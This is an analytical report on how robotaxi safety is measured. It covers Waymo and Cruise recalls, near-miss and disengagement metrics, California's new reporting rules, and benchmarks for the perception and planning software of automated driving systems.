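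The Waymo was therefore driving legally, and it may have braked better than a person would have. It is less clear whether it should have gone more slowly past a line of cars dropping off children. Nolte and colleagues raised the same question about pedestrians hidden between parked vehicles. It can't be answered from crash rates, in which the collision is only one more pedestrian injury.

### Closed freeway lanes

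Waymo's problems with freeway construction began in Phoenix, where six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones on April 11 and 19, 2026. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars could drive into freeway construction zones because the software sometimes failed to recognize the zones and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) confirms that Waymo reported the recall of 3,871 vehicles before it had a remedy. The eventual update improved recognition of construction zones, changed the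 software's priorities and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on June 25.

According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three Waymos entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. The next day, another tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, saying their repeated entry into zones with workers and equipment posed an "imminent hazard" to public safety. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions, and it paused freeway driving in its other markets too.

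Waymo then announced two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026; Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The first concerned cars that drove into closed freeway lanes. Hale (*Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026) reported 11 such entries and said Waymo had no final remedy. The second concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026).

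Waymo's published crash rates could not have revealed this fault even if a car had hit someone, because they exclude freeways.

### What recalls are evidence of

A recall report is useful because the company has to describe the defect, the vehicles affected and the steps that led to its decision. It is good evidence that a fault existed but weak evidence that the fault has been fixed, since Waymo's cars passed school buses again after the first recall and entered closed freeway lanes again after the June update. The company also chooses the wording. Cruise called the dragging a "singular incident" in a document that also estimated how often the fault could injure someone else.

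The number of recalls is a poor measure of safety because it also depends on how much a company's cars drive and how hard the company looks for faults. Waymo had at least four recalls in 2026, a year in which its fleet grew and drove many more miles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes one from May, for cars that might slow down but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads.

Reading the reports together, though, shows a pattern that can't be seen in the totals. Cruise's software moved the car to clear the road after a collision. Waymo's software moved cars past school buses to avoid blocking them, and into construction zones partly to avoid other hazards. Each aim is reasonable, but the software acted on it when it was far more important to stay stopped or keep out of the construction zone. Engineers can use this pattern to look for other situations where two reasonable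 aims conflict.

### Harm that crash counts leave out

Robotaxis can cause harm without a collision. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which they interfered with its crews, which is among the few official figures on such harm. The count doesn't show how long crews were delayed or how many people suffered as a result. On December 20, 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymos stopped in place and jammed major intersections. Zipper reports that Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, thinks the company's reliance on remote workers may have contributed.

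Human drivers block fire engines too, so a fair comparison would need to include how many minutes of delay they cause per million miles. But human drivers rarely all stop at once, and a stalled fleet could delay several emergency crews when the city needs them most.

Attempts to keep stalled robotaxis from blocking streets can cause crashes. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have made its cars pull over so readily because the public was angry about blocked streets. He thinks the car should have waited briefly for a remote worker to check the scene, even if that held up some traffic.

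### Whether a lower total excuses the rest

Koopman and Widen argue that a fleet can reduce total harm and still be unacceptable. Their first reason is that courts judge negligence by what a driver did in a particular case, and someone who has saved many lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide." They want the same rule for software, with the manufacturer responsible when a car runs a red light and kills someone. They also want a fleet to do better than human drivers, both in crashes it causes and in crashes overall.

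Their second reason is that risk can shift onto particular groups, as when pedestrian deaths double in their imagined city. In a more extreme hypothetical case, total deaths fall by half but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They cite a European Commission report that recommends that no category of road user face more risk than before, even if the total falls.

The Waymo cases support the first reason better than the second. A person who drove past a school bus's stop arm or through a line of cones would be breaking the law, and a good overall driving record would be no defense. But no Waymo is known to have hit a child at a school bus or a worker in a closed lane, so nobody has shown that either group is in more danger from Waymos than from human drivers.

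The usual reply is that delay also causes deaths. Koopman and Widen trace this argument to a 2017 RAND report by Kalra and Groves, which favored deploying automated cars once they were modestly safer than people instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect. Based on Waymo's figures and its spring 2026 pace, halting the whole fleet for three months would lead to about 10 more serious-injury crashes and nearly 160 more injury crashes of all kinds, assuming that the company's human benchmark is right and that average drivers would make the trips instead.

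This is a strong argument against grounding a fleet with a safety record like Waymo's, but a weak one against narrow restrictions. California barred Waymo only from freeways, where the company has not shown that its cars are safer than human drivers, and still let it drive on city streets. The argument does not support Cruise either, because its driverless cars crashed more often than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco.

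The two sides disagree most about a fault that could appear on any street, in a fleet that is otherwise much safer than human drivers. Waymo has about 20 fewer serious-injury crashes per 100 million miles than its human benchmark, while Cruise's fault would have caused between one and ten over the same distance. If Waymo found such a fault, keeping its cars on the road during the repair would probably prevent more serious injuries than it caused. But Waymo would be knowingly running cars that might drag someone, and in Koopman and Widen's view, preventing injuries elsewhere would not excuse that.

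## Near misses, traffic violations and disengagements

California lets a company apply to run a commercial robotaxi service after 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), an announcement by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). At the rate IIHS found in American cities, human drivers would average 0.2 police-reportable crashes over 50,000 miles. A fleet that crashed just as often would have an 82% chance of finishing the driverless phase without a crash, and a fleet that crashed five times as often would have a 36% chance. Crash counts are therefore very weak evidence of how safe a new applicant's vehicles are.

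Evaluators want events that happen more often than crashes. Surrogate safety measures record how close traffic came to a crash, and evaluators also count traffic violations, hard braking and takeovers by safety drivers. Like all leading indicators, these are useful only if they predict crashes. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) cites two conditions that earlier researchers set for near-crashes. Near-crashes should have causes similar to those of crashes, and their numbers should rise and fall with the number of crashes. Simpson is a safety researcher at TRL, the British laboratory that also produced Perren and colleagues' study. He adds that a measure should be repeatable, hard to manipulate and unlikely to encourage bad driving, and points out that "near miss" has no widely accepted definition.

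### Measuring how close a crash came

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their present speed and direction. For one car following another,

TTC = d / (v₁ − v₂),

where d is the gap, v₁ is the speed of the following car and v₂ is the speed of the car in front. A car that is 20 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a TTC of 2 seconds. If the following car is no faster than the one in front, the TTC is infinite. *AgentDrive* (2026), a dataset of simulated driving scenarios, uses thresholds of 1 second for a near miss and 0.5 seconds for an unsafe event.

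Post-encroachment time (PET) suits paths that cross. It is the time between the first road user leaving the area where the paths cross and the second one arriving there. If a car turning left clears the oncoming lane 1.2 seconds before an oncoming car reaches the same spot, the PET is 1.2 seconds. Analysts observe both times, so they don't have to assume how the vehicles would have moved. But an oncoming driver who brakes hard to avoid a crash arrives later, which increases the PET and can make an emergency look like a comfortable gap.

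Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) comes from engineers at Mobileye, which makes driving automation. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out to turn the legal duty of care into mathematics. They accept that no car can guarantee to avoid every crash, since a car boxed in by traffic has no way to escape if a neighbor swerves into it. Their aim is a car that never causes a crash and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. When following another car, it must keep enough distance to stop safely even if the car in front brakes as hard as possible:

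d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/2b − v₂²/2B

Here ρ is the following car's response time, a is its maximum acceleration before it responds, b is the braking it can reliably achieve, and B is the maximum braking of the car in front.

If two cars are traveling at 20 m/s (45 mph) with a 10 m gap between them, their time to collision (TTC) is infinite because the gap isn't closing, so TTC indicates no risk of collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) also accounts for what would happen if the front car braked. If it brakes at 8 m/s², and the following car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a 0.5-second response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², RSS requires a gap of 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m, which is four times the actual gap.

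The RSS result depends heavily on the assumed braking rates. If the following car can also brake at 8 m/s², the required gap falls from 40 m to 13 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want developers and regulators to agree on these values. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used theorem-proving software to prove that cars obeying the following-distance rule don't collide, but the proof applies only within the model, so it doesn't cover an icy road where the car can't brake at the assumed rate.

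### Thirty-three metrics and little agreement

Researchers have proposed many other measures. Singh, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*, compared 33 of them, published between 1967 and 2022, in up to 51 variants. The researchers were on assignment to NHTSA, which funded the work. They studied a simple situation, one vehicle following another on a straight road, using two datasets. One came from ordinary traffic on German highways and contained no collisions. The other came from test-track runs in which vehicles crashed or nearly crashed.

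The researchers found no dominant consensus among the measures. For measures that produce a number, they took pairs of moments and checked whether two measures agreed on which moment was riskier. For yes-or-no measures, they checked whether both gave the same answer. Average agreement was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it varied widely between pairs of measures. Two measures that ranked moments at random would score about 0.5. Even time to collision and a modified version that accounts for acceleration scored only 0.67.

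They tested the 33 measures for agreement, not accuracy, so one of them might still predict crashes well. But the result does mean that a developer free to choose a measure after seeing the data could probably find one that makes its cars look safe. In *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that such measures help engineers pick out dangerous situations for further testing, but can't establish the overall safety of an ADS by themselves.

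### Checking near misses against crashes

Li and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested whether hard braking is associated with crashes on roads in California and Virginia. They used braking data from cars running Google's Android Auto and crash data from about ten years of police reports. Hard braking was far more common than crashes. California's local roads had about 30,000 hard-braking events and 7.5 crashes per million miles, or roughly 4,000 hard-braking events for every crash.

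In both Virginia and California, stretches of road with more hard braking also had more crashes, after the researchers adjusted for factors such as road type, ramps and number of lanes. The link was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23, compared with 0.02 in California. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the braking rate goes with 17% more crashes in Virginia but only about 1% more in California. Both results are statistically significant, but a 1% increase is too small to be much use for prediction.

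The study also compares places rather than drivers. One of its examples is a short stretch of freeway in the San Francisco Bay Area where traffic from US-101 and I-880 has to merge. The rate of hard braking there is more than 70 times the average for California freeways, and the stretch had over 80 crashes in ten years. A bad merge makes everyone brake and causes crashes, but if two robotaxi fleets use the same merge, the one that brakes harder isn't necessarily more dangerous.

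Extreme value theory (EVT) goes further by estimating a crash rate from near misses, without any crash records. Hydrologists use the same mathematics to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. In traffic, analysts find the shortest TTC in each encounter and keep the encounters below some threshold, such as 1.5 seconds. They fit a curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to how quickly encounters become rarer as the TTC gets shorter. Then they extend the curve to a TTC of zero, which is a crash. The chance that an encounter below the threshold becomes a crash is

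R = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where u is the threshold, σ describes how spread out the encounters are and ξ describes the shape of the curve's tail. Multiplying R by the number of such encounters in a year gives the expected number of crashes.

Small errors in ξ can greatly change the estimated number of crashes. Suppose an intersection has 5,000 encounters a year below 1.5 seconds, and σ is 0.3. If ξ is −0.1, about one encounter in 1,000 becomes a crash, or 5 crashes a year. The estimate rises to 16 a year if ξ is −0.05 and falls to one every two years if ξ is −0.15. At −0.2, the estimated probability of a crash is zero. Analysts have to estimate ξ from the closest encounters, which are the rarest in their data.

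*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) applies extreme value theory (EVT) to near misses from simulated traffic at five intersections in Leeds, England. When a machine-learning model trained on real traffic drove the simulated cars, the predictions were in line with police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2023. When an older rule-based model drove them, EVT gave no meaningful predictions, probably because the researchers had not tuned that model to the intersections. Counting the crashes in the machine-learning simulation also gave poor predictions, because the simulated crashes, unlike the near misses, were unrealistic.

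This is encouraging evidence for EVT, but the test was easy to pass. An intersection with three crashes in three years has a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.9 crashes a year, so quite different predictions would all fit its record.

Extreme value theory also assumes that a crash is a more extreme version of a near miss, but some failures of automated cars don't fit that assumption. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian because its software misclassified a collision that had already happened. No record of close calls in ordinary traffic would have revealed that fault.

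### When a human threshold misjudges a machine

The studies by Li and Liu concern human driving, real or simulated. Simpson warns that some measures may apply differently to an ADS, and the RSS formula shows how. Suppose a person takes 1.5 seconds to respond and an ADS takes 0.1 seconds. Both are following at 20 m/s, both might accelerate at 2 m/s² before responding, and all the cars can brake at 8 m/s². The person needs a gap of 40 m and the ADS needs 2.5 m. A 10 m gap would therefore be dangerous for the person but enough for the ADS to avoid hitting the car in front, although a human driver behind the ADS may still be too close to stop.

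The same time to collision (TTC) can also be more dangerous for an automated driving system (ADS) than for a human driver. Suppose a truck is stopped in the lane 60 m ahead of a car traveling at 20 m/s, so the TTC is 3 seconds. A person who responds in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² stops after 55 m. Software that takes 2 seconds to classify the truck as a real obstacle, then brakes equally hard, needs 65 m, so the car hits the truck. A TTC threshold that separates safe from unsafe human driving could therefore overstate the danger from one ADS and understate the danger from another.

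Near-miss rates are also hard to compare because few human-driven cars record near misses the way automated cars do. Perren and colleagues recommend collecting matching data from human drivers, either in a study that records their everyday driving or from fleets that already carry cameras and other monitoring equipment.

It is easier to test whether near misses predict an ADS's own crashes, and Waymo now has enough crashes to try. Its published rate implies about 180 injury crashes through June 2026, spread over five areas and many software releases. If Waymo published near misses for each area and release, outside researchers could check whether those with more near misses also had more crashes.

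### Disengagements

A disengagement happens when a human takes over from an ADS during testing, because the system prompts a takeover or the safety driver decides to step in. California used to require companies to report disengagements. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the reports covered any deactivation of the automated mode, including routine and precautionary ones. Simpson writes that people came to see companies with few disengagements per mile as safer.

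The counts could not support that comparison. Simpson notes that the same system may disengage more often in a dense city than on a quiet motorway, so a company could improve its figure by testing on easier roads. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same objection. They also doubt that near-accidents have a steady relationship to accidents in the rare, difficult cases, even if disengagements do represent near-accidents.

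A company also looks better on disengagement counts when its safety drivers intervene less. Suppose two companies test identical software on identical roads, and in 100,000 miles each company's drivers meet 100 situations in which they doubt the car can cope. One company tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, so they take over 100 times. The other tells them to wait until a crash looks likely, and they take over 10 times. The second company looks ten times better, even though its software is the same and its testing puts the public at greater risk.

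The California DMV says it dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights." Its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules approved in April 2026, instead requires companies to report each time a test driver takes over because of a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. Companies must describe the cause in language a non-technical person can understand, and they must report the event even if a simulation predicts that it would have ended harmlessly. They must also report their test mileage every month.

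Industry commenters had asked for this narrower measure, arguing that the old one produced too many reports of routine events. It removes many of those reports, but companies now have to decide what counts as a malfunction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish hardware or software faults from bad driving decisions by a system that is otherwise working as designed. Cruise's left-turn crash in 2022, for example, followed a wrong prediction about another car. If a safety driver had taken over in time, Cruise might have argued that nothing had malfunctioned, and the DMV could have replied that its definition includes degraded performance. The new reports still depend on a driver taking over, so the incentive to wait remains.

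For driverless test cars, companies instead report immobilizations, which are cases where a car stops in traffic and a person has to move it. Each report states how many minutes the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, stood on rail tracks or was near other stalled cars from the same company.

### Hard braking

The same rules require companies to report hard braking by their test fleets, defined as deceleration above 5 m/s² that lasts at least half a second and reduces speed by at least 3 m/s. Companies must also state what the car was braking for, how far away it was and how fast the gap was closing. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the TTC, so the DMV will be able to distinguish a late emergency stop from an early one. Companies can also enter "no recognized object," which should help identify cars that brake for nothing.

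California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies applying for a commercial permit to submit a year of data on these events. The minimum test mileage would be expected to produce less than one crash, so these events provide much more information. But the rule covers only roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, which excludes streets like the 25 mph one in Santa Monica where a Waymo hit a child.

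A regulator that simply preferred fewer hard-braking events would give developers a dangerous incentive to make their software slower to brake. Hard braking probably spared the child in Santa Monica a worse injury, but it left Cruise's left-turning car in another driver's path, so someone has to examine the circumstances of each event.

### Traffic violations

Since July 1, 2026, police in California have been able to issue the company a notice when they see an automated car break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it urgent because the car seemed dangerous.

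Simpson reports a statistically significant relationship between violations and collisions among human drivers, and he expects the same for automated cars, especially for right-of-way violations. Running a red light, for example, puts any car in the path of cross traffic, whether a human or an ADS is driving. The relationship may be weaker in automated cars for some other violations, such as speeding. People who speed are more likely to be reckless in other ways, so a speeding ticket is partly evidence about the driver's character. An ADS that exceeds the limit by 3 mph to keep up with traffic may do so because engineers chose that setting, which is little evidence that it will also run red lights.

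The number of police notices also depends on where officers are and what they see. A robotaxi is easy to spot, while most violations by human drivers go unseen. Waymo's failures to stop for school buses in Austin were discovered partly because the buses carried cameras. Vehicle logs could give a more complete count, but few human drivers have comparable logs.

Fixed cameras would avoid much of this difficulty because they record everyone who passes. A city with red-light cameras could compare how many times robotaxis and human drivers run the light per thousand passes through the same intersection. Neither the company nor a police officer would decide which violations to record.

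## Test scores for perception, prediction and planning

Engineers can count near misses and violations only once a car is driving on real streets. Before that, they score its software on recorded or simulated traffic, often with a benchmark, which is a fixed dataset or simulator with a scoring rule. Scoring takes minutes or days and doesn't require millions of miles of driving.

### A score for each part

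A detector finds objects in camera or lidar data, draws a box around each and gives the box a confidence level. Precision is the share of boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Accepting less confident boxes usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

Suppose a scene contains four cars and a detector returns five boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision, the share of boxes so far that are right, is 1 when the detector finds the first and second cars and ¾ when it finds the third. It never finds the fourth, which counts as 0. Average precision is ¼ × (1 + 1 + ¾ + 0), or 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this score over classes such as cars and pedestrians.

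Researchers differ on when a detected box counts as matching a real object. For average precision, *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) required the two to overlap by at least 70% of the space they fill together. The nuScenes Detection Score, named after a dataset of 1,000 street scenes from Boston and Singapore, requires only that their centers be close. Half of that score is mean average precision (mAP), and the other half reflects errors in properties such as position, size, heading and speed.

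The usual score for prediction is average displacement error, the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions of a road user:

ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖yₜ − ŷₜ‖,

where yₜ is the predicted position at time step t, ŷₜ is the actual one and T is the number of steps. Because traffic can develop in several ways, models usually output several paths with probabilities. A common variant, minADE, scores only the path closest to what happened. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a Waymo study, also weight each path's error by its probability.

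The choice between minADE and a probability-weighted error would matter in a case like Cruise's left-turn crash. Suppose software gives an oncoming car a 90% chance of turning right and a 10% chance of going straight, and the car goes straight. If the predicted right turn is off by 8 m on average and the predicted straight path by 0.5 m, minADE is an excellent 0.5 m. The weighted error is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 7.25 m, which better reflects the danger to a planner that relies on the more likely path.

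Engineers can also score a plan by its distance from the path a human drove, or let the software drive a simulated route. Bench2Drive, a benchmark with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, calculates a Driving Score by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the factors as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes 90% of a route, hits a vehicle and runs a red light scores 90 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 38.

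One version of the rules also multiplies the score by 0.7 each time the car drives too slowly. Under that version, a car that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian scores 50, while one that hits nobody but drives too slowly twice scores 49. The Driving Score measures general competence and is a poor guide to harm.

### What an average hides

A detector that finds pedestrians in 99% of the frames in which they appear, running at ten frames a second, has 30 chances to find someone who is in view for three seconds. If its misses are random, the chance of missing that person in any given ten frames in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. Tracking software can bridge a gap of one or two frames, so random misses do almost no harm.

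Now suppose that 1% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, and the detector misses them in every frame but always finds everyone else. It still scores 99%, but the car fails to detect a wheelchair user for the whole time they are crossing the road. Engineers can look for such gaps by scoring each group separately, but only for groups that someone thought to label. Koopman and Widen give the example of construction workers in yellow, a category few people would have thought to create.

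### Injecting errors on purpose

Engineers can learn which errors matter by corrupting what the perception software reports and watching what the car does. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) simulated a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights while other vehicles drove across its path. They ran 8,695 simulations with normal perception and 9,661 with one of six kinds of perception error.

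About 1% of the normal runs ended in a collision. Injecting errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.1 overall, but the effect depended on the kind of error.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to normal runs |
|---|---|
| Failing to detect a vehicle | 5.2 |
| A blind region | 4.9 |
| Objects reported at the wrong angle | 2.5 |
| Phantom vehicles | 2.2 |
| Delayed information | 1.8 |
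| Objects shifted in a straight line | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

Permanent errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.9 and intermittent ones by 2.3, which supports the point about scattered misses. Errors with a probability of 1% or 5% had no detectable effect on collisions, although the interval for 5% includes an increase of about half. Errors with a probability of 50% multiplied the odds by 8.5.

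The same error could be harmless or dangerous depending on the traffic. Shifting everything 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, but the same shift to the left had no detectable effect. Missing or inventing the first vehicle in the cross traffic multiplied the odds by 6.1, while doing the same with the third cut them to about a quarter. A single detection score can't reflect these differences. The multipliers apply only to this intersection and this driving software.

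In the same study, the average closest distance to another vehicle fell from 8.6 m to 7.0 m when errors were injected, but the reduction was about as large at an error probability of 1% as at 25%. If the errors were bringing the vehicles closer together, more errors should have had a larger effect. Some other difference between the runs with and without injected errors may therefore explain part of the reduction.

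### Weighting errors by their effect on driving

Mean average precision gives a falsely detected car directly ahead the same weight as one 30 m behind. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) proposed weighting each error by how much it changes the car's plan. They trained a neural network to predict the probability that a car will drive to each position, given the objects around it. They ran this planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then measured the difference between the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the probability of a position given the true objects and q is its probability given the detected ones.

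Suppose the planner gives a 90% chance of stopping when it is given the true objects. If the detector misses a pedestrian ahead and the chance falls to 10%, the divergence between the two distributions is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or 1.76. If the detector misses a distant parked car and the chance falls to 89%, the divergence is about 0.0005. In scenes where the new metric and standard ones disagreed about which detections were worse, people agreed with it 79% of the time.

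A large change of plan isn't always dangerous, though. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) objects that the metric doesn't account for the surroundings and often overstates or understates how serious an error is. For example, swerving around a phantom obstacle on an empty road may do no harm, while braking half a second late, a much smaller change, may kill someone. The paper proposes measuring how much worse the error makes the plan by the planner's own criteria.

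*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) weights an error by the effort needed to avoid the collision it could cause. For example, a car traveling at 20 m/s has to brake at 3.3 m/s² to stop for an obstacle 60 m away, but at 8 m/s² if it doesn't detect the obstacle until it is 25 m away.

Schreier and colleagues tested whether scores weighted by the plan predict driving better. They put 16 detectors, one at a time, into the same driving software and ran it on 36 routes in CARLA with each. The absolute correlation with the number of collisions was 0.90 for average precision and 0.91 for the nuScenes Detection Score, but only 0.77 for the average displacement of the plan. The highest correlation, 0.955, came from giving nearby objects more weight in average precision.

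This is evidence against assuming that a metric based on the planner must be better, but the researchers measured how far the plan moved, not the divergence that Philion and colleagues proposed. The high correlations may also overstate how good all the metrics are, because half of the 16 detectors were versions saved midway through training, and detectors are easier to rank when some are clearly worse.

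Another approach is to account for the direction of an error. If a detector places a truck 1 m too far away, the car may brake too late, while placing it 1 m too near usually just makes the car cautious. Standard overlap scores treat the two errors alike. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that rewards boxes that fully cover the object as seen from the car and are no farther away than the object. Combined with the nuScenes Detection Score, it had a 0.925 correlation with simulated collision rates, compared with 0.699 for mAP. Training an end-to-end model to give more weight to the near side of objects reduced its collision rate by nearly 30%.

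The correlation for average precision was 0.90 in one study and 0.70 in the other. A correlation found with one planner and simulator may not hold with others, so a developer would have to repeat the test with its own software.

### Why recorded driving can mislead

Open-loop testing compares a model's plan with recorded driving, so the plan has no effect on what happens next. In closed-loop testing, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions affect the situations it then faces. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with identical prediction errors could drive very differently.

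Researchers nonetheless kept ranking end-to-end models by how closely their planned paths matched those of human drivers in nuScenes. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a simple network that used no camera or lidar data, only information such as the car's speed and past path. It performed comparably to models that used those sensors, with an average error about 20% lower.

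In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past path from the inputs because a human driver had produced it. Their version received only the car's speed, acceleration and turning rate, plus a command such as "turn left". They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two well-known camera-based end-to-end models, and added a check for plans that cross the edge of the road.

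| Model | Average distance from human path (m) | Plans that hit an object (%) | Plans that cross the road edge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on straight at the same speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Car's own motion and command only | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| VAD with blank camera images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
| VAD with its speed reading halved | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 |

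The model without cameras did as well as the others on the two standard scores, because the car drives straight in 73.9% of the data and its current motion is a good guide to the next three seconds. Blanking VAD's cameras reduced its detection score to zero and increased its distance from the human path by only 9 cm, but the share of plans that hit something rose by more than 60%. Li and colleagues conclude that VAD's planning was largely unaffected, which is true of the distance but not of the collision rate, the more important measure for safety.

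Optimizing one score can make a model more dangerous. The driving model UniAD normally adjusts its planned path to avoid other road users. This adjustment reduced the collision rate of its plans from 0.62% to 0.51% but increased the share of plans that crossed the road edge from 1.7% to 7.8%.

Harder data would fix some of the problems with open-loop tests. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that these tests are fast and still useful if researchers choose the scenes and metrics well. *DriveE2E* (2025), which rebuilds real traffic in a simulator, partly supports this. On its more varied scenes, a model based on the car's own motion had the largest open-loop error and also drove worst in closed loop, but UniAD and VAD did not rank consistently across the two tests.

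The main limitation of open-loop tests, which better data can't remove, is that they put the car back on the human's path before every new plan. Suppose a model drifts 10 cm to the left each second. If the test restarts it every second, its error never exceeds 10 cm, but when it drives by itself, it is a meter off course after ten seconds. The human never drove there, so the recording can't show whether the model would recover. Guan and colleagues add that open-loop scores often penalize reasonable alternatives, such as waiting behind a parked van that the human drove around. Closed-loop scores are distorted too, because they depend on the simulator and on the software that turns a path into steering and braking.

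### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

NAVSIM, introduced in 2024, is a compromise between the two kinds of test. It takes one planned path of four seconds through recorded traffic and scores its consequences instead of its distance from the human path:

score = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, DAC is 1 if it stays on the road, and a full violation of either makes the score zero. TTC rewards a safe time to collision, C rewards comfort and EP rewards progress. A path that gets 0.8 for progress and is otherwise perfect scores (5 + 2 + 4)/12, or 0.92. A second version adds traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, but doesn't penalize a violation that the human driver also committed. The recorded traffic never reacts in this calculation, so a car can cut in front of another without making it brake.

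Wang and colleagues collected published results for models tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The table shows five of the eight models with complete results.

| Model | NAVSIM score | NAVSIM collision score | NAVSIM progress score | Bench2Drive Driving Score | Bench2Drive routes without an infraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 | 16% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 | 50% |
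| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 | 42% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 70% |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 | 60% |

SparseDriveV2 had the highest Driving Score found as of spring 2026. Another model, DiffRefiner, completed the largest share of routes without an infraction, at 71.4%. The routes concentrate on 44 kinds of difficult interaction, so failing about three in ten does not show how often the model would fail in ordinary driving. Small leads in Driving Score mean little, because the same model's score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

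The rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the Driving Score was 0.90, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both tests. Distance from the human path predicted the Driving Score poorly. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 for seven models, but the correlation calculated from their table is −0.14. Neither is distinguishable from zero.

NAVSIM is clearly the better predictor, but its collision score correlated at only 0.45 with the Driving Score, compared with 0.83 for its progress score. With eight models, the 0.45 is very uncertain (a rough 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 0.9). The collision scores were also all between 97.8 and 99.5, so the models differed little on this measure. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a high combined score as proof of safety, because much of its predictive power may come from how fast a model drives.

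SafeDrive had the best collision score but only the fifth-best Driving Score of the eight. Wang and colleagues believe its caution led to penalties for driving too slowly. But they also say that under the version of the Bench2Drive rules they used, slow driving is reported separately and doesn't affect the Driving Score, so the cause is unclear.

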